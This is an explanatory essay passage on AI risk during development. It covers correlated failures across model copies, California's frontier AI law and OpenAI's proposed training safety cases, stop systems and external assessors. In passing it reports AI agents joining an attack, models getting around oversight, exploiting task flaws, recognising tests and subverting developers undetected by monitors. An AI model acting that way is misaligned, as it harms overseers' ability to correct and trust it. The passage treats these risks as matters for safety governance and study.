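Copies of a model share their faults. If one Osprey has a cracked gear, most of the others do not, and the fleet's flights are many fairly separate trials. Copies of one model given the same task may all make the same mistake, so a large number of runs can contain much less information than it seems to. A standard correction divides the number of runs, n, by 1 plus (n − 1) times the correlation between them:

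effective runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If a company reports a million safe runs with a correlation ρ of only 0.001, they provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent runs.

Shared faults also shorten the time available for correction, and when copies fail together, there may be no time between the first failure and the rest. All 737 MAXs had the same software, but regulators still had more than four months between the first crash and the second in which they could have grounded the fleet, and they did not. By contrast, about 700 OpenAI agents joined one attack within days.

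Tests can also harm people outside the test site. Transformer contrasts AI with a carmaker that lets employees drive overpowered trucks in a closed arena, where any wreck stays inside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that AI was more like an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who were not even passengers. Tests of older technologies have also harmed bystanders, including villagers near Xichang in 1996. But many tests were remote or small enough to limit the harm, as with the early experimental reactors.

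Reactor trials were small and took place at a remote desert site, which protected people. An AI model in development is isolated only if its developer disconnects it from outside networks, and near the end of training it is already as large and as capable as the version customers will get. In this respect, the nuclear record probably understates how much harm AI could do in development.

### Safety duties before release

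The law has begun to cover AI use inside the companies that develop it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of those assessments, every three months by default. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage.

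In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices match the Californian law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. According to the framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might circumvent oversight. METR asked for broader coverage, including theft, misuse by employees and testing before widespread internal use.

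The largest step came on 28 September, after the summer's incidents, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company wants this documentation to eventually become safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. OpenAI wants the argument made earlier, during training rather than at deployment.

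Its guidelines deal with what the model learns, what it can reach and who is watching:

- **Alignment.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and should track whether it recognises that it is being tested.
- **Containment.** They should let partly trained models attack the test environment under controlled conditions, so that engineers can close the gaps.
- **Monitoring.** They should keep records that an agent cannot alter, and pause a run automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

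Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers' performance reviews would also reflect how well they handled safety. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

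OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. The other weakness is that the developer judges its own argument, so a veto helps only if the people who hold it listen to the engineers. In the Shuttle program, NASA's managers rated the risk of disaster a thousand times lower than its engineers did.

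In November OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal deployment, or from there to public release. According to IT之家, it has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not have to build their own. Its location matters because a way of correcting errors is useful only if the error cannot disable it, as Viking 1 shows.

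Outsiders now get a partial view of training too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether monitors would detect such subversion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they will have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI can ask the assessors to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

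At the end of November OpenAI proposed going further, with limits for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

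One proposed metric for the thresholds is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it before anyone uses the model. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the values are hard to compare between companies, that they do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

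These duties will also affect the next count. If they make training safer but not service, a smaller share of future failures will happen in development. A forecaster who assumed the 91% from 2026 would stay fixed would then be wrong, partly because developers had responded to the failures in that count.
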